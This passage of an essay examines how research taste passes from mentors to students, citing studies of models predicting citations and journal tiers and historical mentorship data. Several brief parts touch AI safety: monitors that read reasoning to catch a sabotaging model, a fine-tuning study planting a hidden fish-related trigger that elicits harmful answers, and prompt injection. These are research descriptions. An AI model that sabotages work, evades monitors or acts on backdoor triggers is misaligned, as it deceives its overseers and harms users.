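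Some heuristics come close to reproducing a mentor's reaction. Olah passes on one from Rachel Prudden, which is to imagine that another group has already published the paper you have in mind and ask whether you are excited to read it. Suppose the junior researcher tries this on her flattery benchmark and pictures herself checking the main table to see which model came first, then closing the file. One written sentence has then led her to foresee the reaction her mentor feared.

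Some heuristics contradict each other. Olah's first exercise asks a mentor to rate the reader's ideas, but the same article includes Christian Szegedy's remark that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov goes further and tells junior researchers not to listen to their advisors. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. To decide which advice fits their own case, readers need some of the judgment they are trying to acquire.

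Experienced researchers disagree about project selection. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes starting with quick tests, sometimes just a few messages to a model, and often working out during the project what the results could be useful for. He points out that little is lost if a direction proves unimportant after a few hours. One commenter replied that others should not copy his approach.

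*How (not) to choose a research project* describes a team with the opposite problem. They began by looking for the single most important research problem, and their first two ideas gave them few ways to find out whether they were wrong. One was to test a method for defining concepts by having people use it on simple ones such as roundness. They came to think that such weak feedback would have made it hard to stay on track.

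Disagreements like this are easier to find when the advice is public. Readers of the published interview can see the objection underneath it, while a junior researcher who hears only Perez's method, in his office, may assume that good researchers work that way.

Readers have more trouble noticing when advice applies to them. In *My Research Process*, Nanda expects people to dismiss his advice on truth-seeking as obvious, and warns that "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." The junior researcher could have read this, agreed with it and still blamed the shorter reasoning for her monitor's worse performance. Her mentor could look at that result and tell her she believed it too soon.

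### One exercise, worked through

Olah's fifth exercise, unlike his first, does not need a mentor. He asks researchers to examine their own taste and that of the people around them. They look for ways that taste has been wrong over the last few years, state the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view, say where they disagree with it, and check whether their research problems serve their goals.

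Suppose the junior researcher applies this to catching an AI system that sabotages its work. Her group uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning, while a neighbouring group wants to detect sabotage from the model's internal activity. She writes the best case she can for the neighbouring group's approach. She argues that companies have a financial reason to shorten written reasoning and that future models may do most of their thinking without writing anything, so monitors that read reasoning could be useless by the time they are needed most.

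Then she writes that she disagrees because methods that use internal activity have their own problems, as her lie detector showed, and because monitors could still be useful for several years. When she compares the two paragraphs, she sees that the groups disagree mainly about how soon written reasoning will stop being informative.

Her current experiment barely addresses this. It compares one model before and after a single round of training, so it might show that the monitor got worse, but not how much shortening the monitor can tolerate. She decides to train several versions with shorter and shorter reasoning and look for the point at which a monitor that reads the reasoning does no better than one that sees only the model's actions.

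Her group can rely on the monitor for longer if it keeps its advantage until the reasoning is a tenth of its original length, but the neighbouring group has a strong argument if the advantage disappears after a cut of one third. Both groups would want to know when the advantage disappears, and she found this question without asking anyone.

The rest of the exercise goes less well. She can say little about her group's past mistakes because she joined recently and the group never published the projects it dropped. A colleague who has been there for four years could probably name several.

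She also cannot tell whether she has found the neighbouring group's strongest argument. A member of that group might say they hardly worry about the length of the reasoning, but expect models to learn to write misleading reasoning. Her new experiment would not address that concern. And if she already liked monitoring, she may have stopped looking for objections once she found one she could answer.

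For these parts, she needs another person to comment on what she wrote. An hour with someone from the neighbouring group might be more useful than her mentor's opinion, since he shares many of her group's assumptions.

### Recorded research sessions

A recording might show things an expert would never think to write down. A film of a working laser could include the frame around the capacitor even if nobody in the laboratory knew it mattered. In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, Matuschak describes trying this by streaming three sessions of his own work, in which he wrote about his disagreement with a book, read a review paper and built a prototype.

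He narrated as he worked, and thinks the videos would have been much less useful without the narration. But he could not think something over while narrating. Explaining his confusion sometimes helped to clear it up, though trying to put half-formed thoughts into words sometimes made them worse.

The audience also changed how he worked. When he got stuck, he felt pressure to give up or switch strategy much sooner than usual, although he had often solved problems by staying with them for hours or weeks. He also had a vague sense of performing, which he worried could make him avoid difficult or strange ideas. This is a serious drawback for teaching research taste, because viewers would want to learn when an experienced researcher persists or gives up, and the stream changes those decisions.

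A mentor could avoid part of the problem by recording his work in silence and explaining it afterwards, much as Schoenfeld went back over his solutions for his students. The explanation might be less accurate, since the mentor would have to remember what he was thinking. Matuschak also suggests posting screen recordings instead of streaming live. He spent the first 20 minutes of a five-hour session on context and motivation, which anyone who joined a live stream late would miss.

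Even a candid five-hour recording of a mentor at work would mostly show tactical taste, such as which plot he checks first and when he suspects a bug. It would seldom show him choosing a problem. A research journal is better for recording those choices. If the mentor writes a few lines explaining why whenever he takes up or drops an idea, readers can later compare his reasons with what happened, and he cannot improve them in hindsight.

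Matuschak doubts that streaming is an efficient way to learn. People told him they learned from his note-writing stream, but he wonders how much they are deluding themselves. The same doubt applies to written guides. Collins could say which laboratories ended up with a working laser, but nobody in this literature seems to have compared the research taste of people who only read guides with that of people who had mentors. Language models that learn about research from text offer only an indirect test.

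## What language models learn about taste from the written record

A language model never works beside a mentor, so whatever judgment it has about research comes from text and from records of people's decisions, such as which papers they cited and which ones a journal accepted. If models learn a lot about research taste this way, some of it must be in the written record, whereas learning nothing would support the view that taste passes only between people who work together.

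A record can contain a verdict without the reasons for it. Suppose the mentor in the earlier example keeps a list of every project pitched to him, with "yes" or "no" beside each. The list would show that he turned down the flattery benchmark, but not that he feared it would produce a table nobody would use. Large language models' training data already includes many written explanations of such judgments, because research guides, reviews and forum arguments are online. In several recent experiments, researchers trained models further on verdicts alone, so comparing a model before and after that training shows what the verdicts add.

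### Predicting which paper gets cited

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by citations. From 2.1 million preprints, the researchers formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper has many more citations than the other. Given both titles and abstracts, a model writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations.

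The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It judges the same pair of papers several times, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers that beat the average reward for that group of answers more likely. Nobody tells the model why a paper did well. In one example, it correctly picked a paper on an optimisation algorithm over a paper on generating training data, with the two published a week apart. Its written reasoning was that optimisation methods stay useful while data pipelines change quickly.

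Each pair is shown to the model twice, once in each order, and counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the paper shown first would score zero. On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7% and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The larger trained model's lead of about one point over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 may have learned from later writing which of these papers became well known.

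Newer papers give better evidence. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, the larger model still improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also got better at mathematics and physics. The full version got better at predicting peer-review scores at a machine learning conference, a measure not based on citations. When both papers were linked to the same faculty member or dealt with similar topics, training still added 8 to 12 points, so the model learned more than which research groups or topics are popular.

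Tong and colleagues then used their smaller judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Given a highly cited paper from 2025, the model writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so with eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven would earn 5/7.

Three large language models then compared the model's ideas from before and after training, and by majority vote chose the later ones 81.5% of the time. But when the model was trained using a judge that had no citation training, its new ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Since equally good ideas would win half the time, most of the improvement did not depend on the judge's citation training. Nobody carried out the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may partly have learned to write abstracts that other language models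 rate highly.

### Predicting where an idea gets published

Citations may also be the wrong measure to learn from. Mahajan and colleagues (2025) found in *TastyBench* that leading models were bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, but suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure of taste. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations build up for years after the decision that matters, and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They instead trained models on that decision, meaning which journal published the work.

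The researchers covered eight social sciences and sorted each field's journals into four tiers with the help of field experts. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. A model had to name the tier from the pitch alone, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

For each field, the researchers fine-tuned small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches, each with a tier label but no explanation. Training the cheapest commercial model cost about $10 per field. All the test pitches came from articles published after June 2025. The best model for each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while leading general-purpose models averaged about 32%.

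In management, Gong and colleagues could also recruit people to do the task.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models, on average | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members, ties excluded | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |

The eleven leading models did little better than guessing, even with instructions based on experts' criteria. Gong and colleagues conclude that tacit standards are lost when put into explicit instructions. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the fine-tuned model learned from 4,479 labelled pitches while the others had only a prompt. A fairer test would train one model on thousands of verdicts alone and another on thousands of reviewers' written reasons.

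The comparison with the editors is also uneven. The 48 editors each rated eight pitches, which gave about three ratings per pitch, and they did not have thousands of practice cases. They also normally see the whole article. An editor who rated a pitch as weak could still be right about the idea even if the article had appeared in a top journal, because excellent data may have got it accepted.

The human raters hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Gong and colleagues think that individual reviewers are noisy but that thousands of their decisions add up to a consistent standard. They call this collective tacit knowledge, the kind that Collins thinks belongs to a community. A simpler possibility is that top journals favour certain topics and theories, which a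 model could learn to spot without judging how good an idea is. Models of different designs mostly did best in the same fields, so there is a pattern in the data, but it's unclear how much of that pattern reflects judgment.

Even if the pattern is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, nobody has put it into words, and a junior researcher can't read it from the model's weights. In management, a version of the model that learned to reason before answering did worse than the versions that only named a tier. Asking a fine-tuned model for its reasons might therefore work no better than asking a mentor to explain a reaction he had before he had reasons for it.

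### Learning one researcher's preferences

A journal's record averages many people's preferences, but a junior researcher usually learns from one mentor. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn an individual's preferences from only 15 choices between pairs of proposals. They worked mainly with seven researchers in quantum algorithms.

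Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. The scores are the same for everyone, but each researcher has their own weights. Suppose proposal A is one point more novel than proposal B and one point less general. For a researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1, A's total is 2 − 1 = 1 point higher, so they prefer A. A researcher with the weights swapped prefers B, because A's total is 1 point lower. The system can also add conditional rules, such as one that discounts novelty when a proposal has no plausible test.

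Fifteen choices are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts with a general model of what makes a proposal good, which it builds using hindsight. A "student" model judges old proposals using only what was known when they were written. A "teacher" model, which is given the later outcomes, uses the student's mistakes to revise the student's scoring guide, rules and notes. The system discards revisions that give away the outcome and keeps the others only if they improve judgments on proposals held back for testing.

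Fan and colleagues never change the student's weights, so everything it learns from hindsight is in text that a person could read. For example, the teacher might find that several high novelty scores rested only on the proposals' own claims, and add a rule requiring independent evidence. This text is much closer to a written rationale than a citation judge is, though a model wrote it after the fact without drawing on anyone's actual reasons.

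With 15 choices per person, the method could reproduce opposite preferences for the same pair of proposals, and the conditional rules captured conflicts that weights alone missed. Users of an interactive version also engaged more with proposals near the top of their personal ranking. This suggests that the system learned which proposals they like, but those may not be the ones that work. The sample is also tiny and mostly from one specialty.

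A mentor could make 15 such choices in one meeting. The junior researcher would then have a short written list of weights and rules to help predict the mentor's verdicts, as advised earlier, and could check the list against his next reaction.

### Proposing what a field does next

Choosing between two abstracts is easier than coming up with either one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and asked for research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026.

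The researchers broke each proposal and paper into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Matches on parts that papers rarely share count for more. If half of all papers share their type of contribution with a similar paper, a match on it has a weight of 1, while a match on something that only one paper in 32 shares has a weight of 5. The main score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that the agents' proposals also contain.

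Human researchers don't score highly on this measure either. The 2026 papers matched each other at rates of 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The agents reached about 18% of that level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms. They did a little better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level. The models included Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are far from the strongest available, so better models might narrow the gap. Giving the agents more context about the field and having them generate many more proposals did not close it.

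The agents often identified the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but rarely the same approaches or plans. In the monitoring project, for example, an agent might propose studying whether shorter reasoning weakens monitors, but not think of training several versions to find where the monitor loses its advantage.

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that everyone missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals did worse than the 2026 papers, most of all on expected success, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. The researchers conclude that these unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

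That is probably right on average, but the test favours the papers. Their ideas had survived months of work, while researchers had dropped the failed ones without publishing. Experts who don't know a proposal's source can still see that it is unfamiliar, and they may expect unfamiliar approaches to fail. To find the rare good idea that a field has missed, someone would have to carry out some of the unmatched proposals.

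### Tests on alignment research

Baig and colleagues tested whether models can judge which alignment projects are worth doing, which none of the experiments above did. They used 92 pairs of proposals on which one of their researchers had a strong preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

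Part of the problem was that models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, even though the researchers' instructions, which the models had also read, said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Still, most models did better with the written instructions than without them.

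In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, Roytburg and Shi (2026) tested tactical taste. They took four alignment papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals, and another model checked whether any proposal was essentially the same study as a hidden experiment.

| Paper | Hidden findings | Found by at least one model | Found by GPT-5.5, on average |
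|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 5.0 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 1.2 |

*Conditional Misalignment* fine-tuned a model on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. The model seemed well behaved on standard questions but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Other models easily predicted some follow-ups, such as changing the share of poisonous recipes. None predicted the paper's turn to inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that it will not appear later. The paper found that this technique can also leave a hidden trigger. Even after Roytburg and Shi revealed one of these findings, the models found a closely related one in only about a quarter of runs.

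This could mean that the models lack the taste to connect two lines of research or, as Roytburg and Shi point out, that the prompt led them to stay close to the original experiment. Some of the models' unmatched proposals seem sensible, such as making the fish recipes safe and all the others poisonous to see whether the effect depends on the particular cue. A good paper is only one of many ways to follow up a finding, so a low score is weak evidence of bad taste.

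In the comments, a reader showed that the test for whether models had memorised the papers was unreliable, because it flagged a model released before the paper it was supposed to have memorised. Roytburg accepted this and ran a different check, and he and the reader agreed that memorisation probably did not drive the results. The reader was more concerned about the small number of papers and samples.

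### Beating 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce a specific failure, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a literature review, proposed methods, trained the small model for about half an hour per method, and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks.

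A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

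Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part.

On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If they scored 150 methods evenly over 48 hours, they had tried about 27 by then. So their first ideas were probably no better than the best human ones, and they won by trying many methods and quickly learning which worked. A human researcher with the same 27 attempts might have done as well, but would have cost $150 an hour instead of about $4.

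Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, which Chen and colleagues suggest means that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such tasks. But all of the agents had read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. When the literature review was removed from a run on flattery, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was tried only once. In the main flattery run, 98% of the methods built on a single published approach. The agents may have had little use for a researcher's personal advice because they had already read so much human research.

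People had also made the most important choices beforehand, namely which failures to work on and how to measure them. The measurements mattered a great deal. When agents working on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, could see their score on only one benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. The experiment shows that agents can search well once someone has chosen a good problem and good tests, but it provides little evidence about whether agents could make those choices themselves.

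### From verdicts to human judgment

The work on citations and journals is good evidence that taste leaves some trace in the written record. Small models learned to predict what a field rewards, for papers they had never seen, without anyone explaining the choices to them. At least part of a mentor's sense of what his field will value can therefore be learned from that record.

A junior researcher may not be able to get this sense by reading. The models made thousands of guesses and had each one corrected, while a reader of published papers usually knows where they appeared before forming an opinion. Going through Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs at one per minute would take a person about six years of full-time work, but Gong and colleagues' 4,479 management pitches would take only about 75 hours. Junior researchers could go through the pitches one at a time, guessing the tier of each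 before seeing the answer. If their guesses improved on new pitches, that would show that people can learn at least this kind of judgment from verdicts alone. Giving half of the group the reviewers' reasons as well would show how much those reasons help.

Such training would still leave out much of problem choice. Every paper in Tong and colleagues' pairs was good enough for someone to finish and post, and even Gong and colleagues' lowest tier consists of published articles, so a model trained on this work learns to rank only ideas that became papers. A mentor spends much of his time turning down ideas that should not get that far, and those ideas, like the lie detector he rejected in a minute, will never appear in this kind of data.

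In alignment, the verdicts may also reward the wrong thing. The flattery benchmark could collect hundreds of citations because researchers who measure flattery need a benchmark, and a citation judge might well rate it above the monitoring project. But a citation count doesn't measure whether the benchmark's results would change anyone's plans.

A better training signal would be a record of which projects reduced the risk from AI, but nobody has one, because much of that risk concerns future systems and researchers disagree about which past work has helped. The preferences that Baig and colleagues collected come closer than citations, but they record only what ten researchers expected to be useful. Fan and colleagues' method could turn later outcomes into rules that people can read, but alignment researchers would first have to agree on which outcomes count as successes.

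## Evidence from science and education on what mentors pass on

Alignment is too young a field to show how a good mentor affects a whole career, but older sciences have records of who supervised whom that go back generations. The best-known finding from them comes from *Scientific Elite* (1977), for which the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied 92 American Nobel laureates and interviewed 41 of them at length. She found that 48 had worked under other laureates as graduate students or assistants. Eleven laureates had trained with the physicist Ernest Rutherford.

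### Laureates who trained under laureates

Very few professors are laureates, so 48 out of 92 is far more than chance would produce. But a selection effect could produce the same figure even if laureates taught their students nothing. Suppose a field has 1,000 students and its laureates take the 100 most promising. Ten of those 100 later win the prize, and so do ten of the other 900. Half of the winners then trained under a laureate, and the laureates' students won nine times as often as the other students, only because of whom the laureates took on.

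Zuckerman knew about this problem and described masters and apprentices as choosing each other. A laureate has many applicants, and an ambitious student finds out early whose laboratory to apply to. Some of the sorting happens even earlier, in childhood. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found that the average science laureate grew up in a household around the 87th to 90th percentile of socioeconomic status.

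A laureate can also help a student win a prize without improving the student's judgment, because laureates can nominate candidates and the student probably works in an area where prizes are more common.

More recent counts have the same weakness. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports that an analysis in Nature linked 702 of 736 laureates into a single academic family. But the links run through any mentor, over many generations, so most ordinary scientists could easily belong to the same family. We would need to know how many do to interpret the number.

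Assigning mentors by lottery could harm the careers of the students who lost, so researchers have instead looked for cases where similar students ended up with different mentors.

### Early and late students of the same mathematicians

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, compared students who joined their mentors at different points in the mentors' careers. They used a genealogy of mathematicians to follow 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and measured success by how many students each person went on to train. This measure is odd, but mathematicians with more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more students than other mathematicians.

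To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the links between mentors and students 1,000 times, keeping each person's graduation year and number of students the same, and compared the real genealogy with the shuffled ones.

Among students of mentors who trained ten or more people over their careers, those who graduated in the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mentors who trained only one or two people went on to train 37% more than expected.

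If prolific mentors had a skill that they kept for life and passed on, their last students should have gained at least as much as their first. Malmgren and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why the last students gained less, and their data fit either one. The mentors may have spent less effort on each student as time went on, or students with bigger ambitions may have sought them out while the mentors were early in their careers.

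The way they grouped the mentors allows another explanation. They classified mentors as prolific based on their whole careers, including students who arrived decades later. A mentor whose first students flourish becomes better known and attracts more students, so the early students' success may partly explain why the mentor was counted as prolific.

### Mentors with matching records

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to find mentors who would have attracted equally able students. They used supervision and publication records for 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to group mentors who were alike on 11 measures, such as field, university rank, number of students, and yearly publications and citations. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The study included only those of that mentor's students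 who had graduated before the prize, so none of them could have chosen the mentor because of it.

Compared with students of the other mentors, students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a scientific prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the student's own citations and university, these figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. As in mathematics, a mentor's earlier students did better than later ones, and students whose mentors had many students did worse.

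The two groups of students looked similar when they graduated. About 5% of each group got a first job at a university in the top of three bands, and a sample of IQ scores from Mensa showed no difference. The students of future prizewinners averaged fewer citations for the first ten years (28 a year, compared with 37), but then overtook the others.

The slow start makes it less likely that the future prizewinners simply had the most able students. It also fits the idea that they taught their students to take on harder or less fashionable problems, which would take longer to bring success.

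But the students could have differed in a way that neither first jobs nor IQ scores would show. A student might visit two laboratories with identical publication records and find one much more exciting because its professor is working on the idea that will later win a prize. That student already had good research taste and used it to choose the mentor. If many students chose this way, the future prizewinners' students would have had better taste from the first day.

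The mentor's reputation could also help students after they graduate. A student who graduated ten years before the prize could not have chosen the mentor for it, but most scientific honours come long after graduation, when the mentor is famous and can nominate former students. The students' late rise might even begin when the mentor wins the prize. Ma and colleagues could check this by aligning the students' careers by the year of the mentor's prize instead of the year of graduation.

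Their own figures suggest that contacts played some part. Students whose mentor belonged to the National Academy had about 2.1 times the odds of entering it themselves, even after the adjustments, compared with only 1.4 times for students whose mentor was a future prizewinner. Academy members elect new members, so a mentor who is a member can help in ways unrelated to teaching.

Ma and colleagues think that tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems, frame questions and present findings, may explain their results. They did not measure any of these skills and call for research that does. Others have been less careful. The network scientist Roberta Sinatra told Chemistry World that "there is a hidden know-how that passes from mentor to protégé." *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article about the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, presents the same figures as scientific proof that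 mentorship influences careers.

Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, and he worried that remote work would hurt students' careers. The Covid pandemic may make it possible to test this. If he is right, students who met their mentors mostly by video during their PhDs should do worse than those who graduated just before them, and the gap should be larger for students of the best mentors. The results won't be clear for at least another decade if the late rise that he and his colleagues observed is typical.

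### The professors expelled from Nazi Germany

The study that comes closest to random assignment uses the Nazi purge of German universities. In April 1933, the government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

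Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals in *Quality Matters* to study 690 people who received mathematics PhDs from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by averaging how often other researchers cited its professors' articles. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, the department scores 2. Its score drops to 1.5 if the government dismisses the best of them and rises to 2.5 if it dismisses the weakest. The dismissals lowered quality in some departments and raised it in others, though the dismissed professors' average score was about four times that of those who stayed.

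He then compared how students' results changed in departments that the dismissals affected to different degrees. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal fell from 30% before 1933 to 15% afterwards at Göttingen, and from 20% to 18% at Munich. Something that affected all of Germany could explain the 2-point drop at Munich and 2 points of the 15-point drop at Göttingen. The other 13 points would be due to Göttingen's loss of professors. Because he compared each department with its own past, it does not matter that Göttingen had better students to begin with.

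Waldinger expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much departments typically differ from the average.

| Outcome for PhD students | Average | Change if faculty quality is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any later citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
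| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and selection is much less likely to explain them than it is to explain the findings on prizewinners. The 1938 graduates had entered university in 1930 on average, so most of the students had started before anyone knew which professors would leave. Jewish students faced discrimination of their own, but excluding them did not change the results.

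Some selection could remain because German students of the time changed university about once during their studies, and the best ones often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their PhD. After 1933, some of these students may have gone elsewhere. Waldinger controlled for the father's occupation in some versions of the analysis, but that would capture only part of the difference between students who moved and those who stayed.

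Losing a professor halfway through a dissertation is also disruptive, even if the professor was a poor teacher. The disruption probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Students in departments that lost their weaker professors were disrupted too, while the average quality of their department went up.

Waldinger's evidence for the apprenticeship claim is limited mainly because he measured whole departments. Some students at Göttingen lost a supervisor, but students there also lost lecturers, seminars and a place that other mathematicians liked to visit. Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited supervisors suffered most, which suggests that supervisors in particular mattered. It also reported Waldinger's conclusion that the effect did not come merely from having more students per professor.

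In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger asked whether the dismissals also harmed the professors who stayed. Losing good co-authors reduced their output, but the quality of their local colleagues made no difference. So good local colleagues seem to matter much more to people who are still learning. Waldinger's explanation is that students do not yet have a professional network outside their university. If so, some of what students lost was access to other mathematicians, which a well-connected professor with ordinary taste might also have given them.

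The loss of equipment is a less likely explanation. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, losing 10% of a science department's human capital reduced its output by about 0.21 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by about 0.05. Buildings probably matter even less in mathematics, where people need little more than a library.

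### Leaving the mentor's topic

None of this shows whether students learned to choose good problems or only to solve the ones their mentors chose. A mentor with good taste could give a student an excellent problem, and the student could build a career on it. That student would probably do best by staying close to the mentor's work.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite. Students were more likely to win prizes if their topics differed from their mentor's and if they wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. According to the paper's regression table, someone who wrote 20% of their papers with the mentor had about 24% lower odds of winning a prize than someone who wrote 10%. A number in the paper's text implies a smaller difference of about 14%. They conclude that mentors pass on general skills that students can apply to new topics.

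That would support the apprenticeship claim, but the numbers cover whole careers, and a long, successful career reduces the mentor's share of a researcher's papers whether or not independence helped. Someone who publishes five papers with a mentor and then leaves research has written all of their papers with the mentor. If they instead spend 30 years as a professor, those five may end up as 3% of their papers, with later work on topics that didn't exist when they graduated. Ma and colleagues adjusted for citations and number of co-authors, which should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

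*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using only information available at the end of training. The study covered 18,856 people, mostly in neuroscience and other life sciences, who had one mentor for their PhD and another as a postdoc, the temporary research job that often follows. It compared the words in researchers' abstracts to measure how similar their work was, leaving out papers they had written together. Success meant later training at least one student or postdoc, which usually requires a permanent research position. About 60% of the trainees never did.

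Trainees were more likely to succeed if their two mentors did different work and their own work resembled both. For example, someone might learn from the first mentor how to record brain activity and from the second how to build computer models, then use the models to explain the recordings. This lets them ask a question that neither mentor was in a position to ask. Liénard and colleagues call this kind of combination "intellectual synthesis."

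It is close to what people mean by problem choice, but there are simpler explanations. A scientist with two skills can apply for jobs in two fields, and two mentors who work on different things know different people.

The mentors' own success also mattered, though only slightly. For each additional trainee per decade that a postdoctoral mentor supervised, the postdoc's odds of staying in research were 8.9% higher, equivalent to a chance of about 42% instead of 40%.

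Liénard and colleagues tested two ways in which the choice of mentor might explain their results. Neither moving from a less to a more prolific mentor nor moving into a thriving subfield predicted success. They did not test the most obvious possibility, that prolific mentors get the best applicants.

Postdoctoral mentors seemed to matter more than PhD supervisors. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications ‘more important for career than PhD success’* (2025) reports similar results from a newer study of the careers of more than 45,500 postdocs. Those who published a well-cited paper as a postdoc were much more likely to stay in academia, while a well-cited paper from the PhD made no such difference. People may learn the most important things late in their training, or hiring committees may just look at the most recent papers.

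Having very different mentors is also risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry in *A genealogical approach to academic success* (2020). Students with several supervisors did better than students with one. But when the supervisors came from different specialties, students were more likely both to train many students of their own and to train none. The researchers think that attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail but occasionally lead to something new.

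### Letting students choose the problem

The most direct evidence on problem choice comes from Japanese studies by Sotaro Shibayama and his colleagues, who examined who makes which decisions during a PhD. In *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, Shibayama (2019) studied 162 life science professors and their 791 PhD students. He distinguished autonomy, or how far students make their own decisions, from exploration. A PhD student, like a fellow with an assigned project, can have plenty of autonomy without ever choosing a question.

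Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, focused on the early steps of research, which include choosing what to work on. Life scientists who had more autonomy in these steps during their training later tended to be more independent. This supports the common-sense view that people learn to choose problems through practice.

Independence doesn't guarantee good judgment, however, since a scientist can independently choose dull problems. Professors also usually give more freedom to students who already have good ideas, so the freedom may be a sign of ability rather than a cause of it. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *Research independence*, found that French PhD students who worked more independently of their supervisors were more likely to start an academic career, but also that independence depended on what the students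 and supervisors were like.

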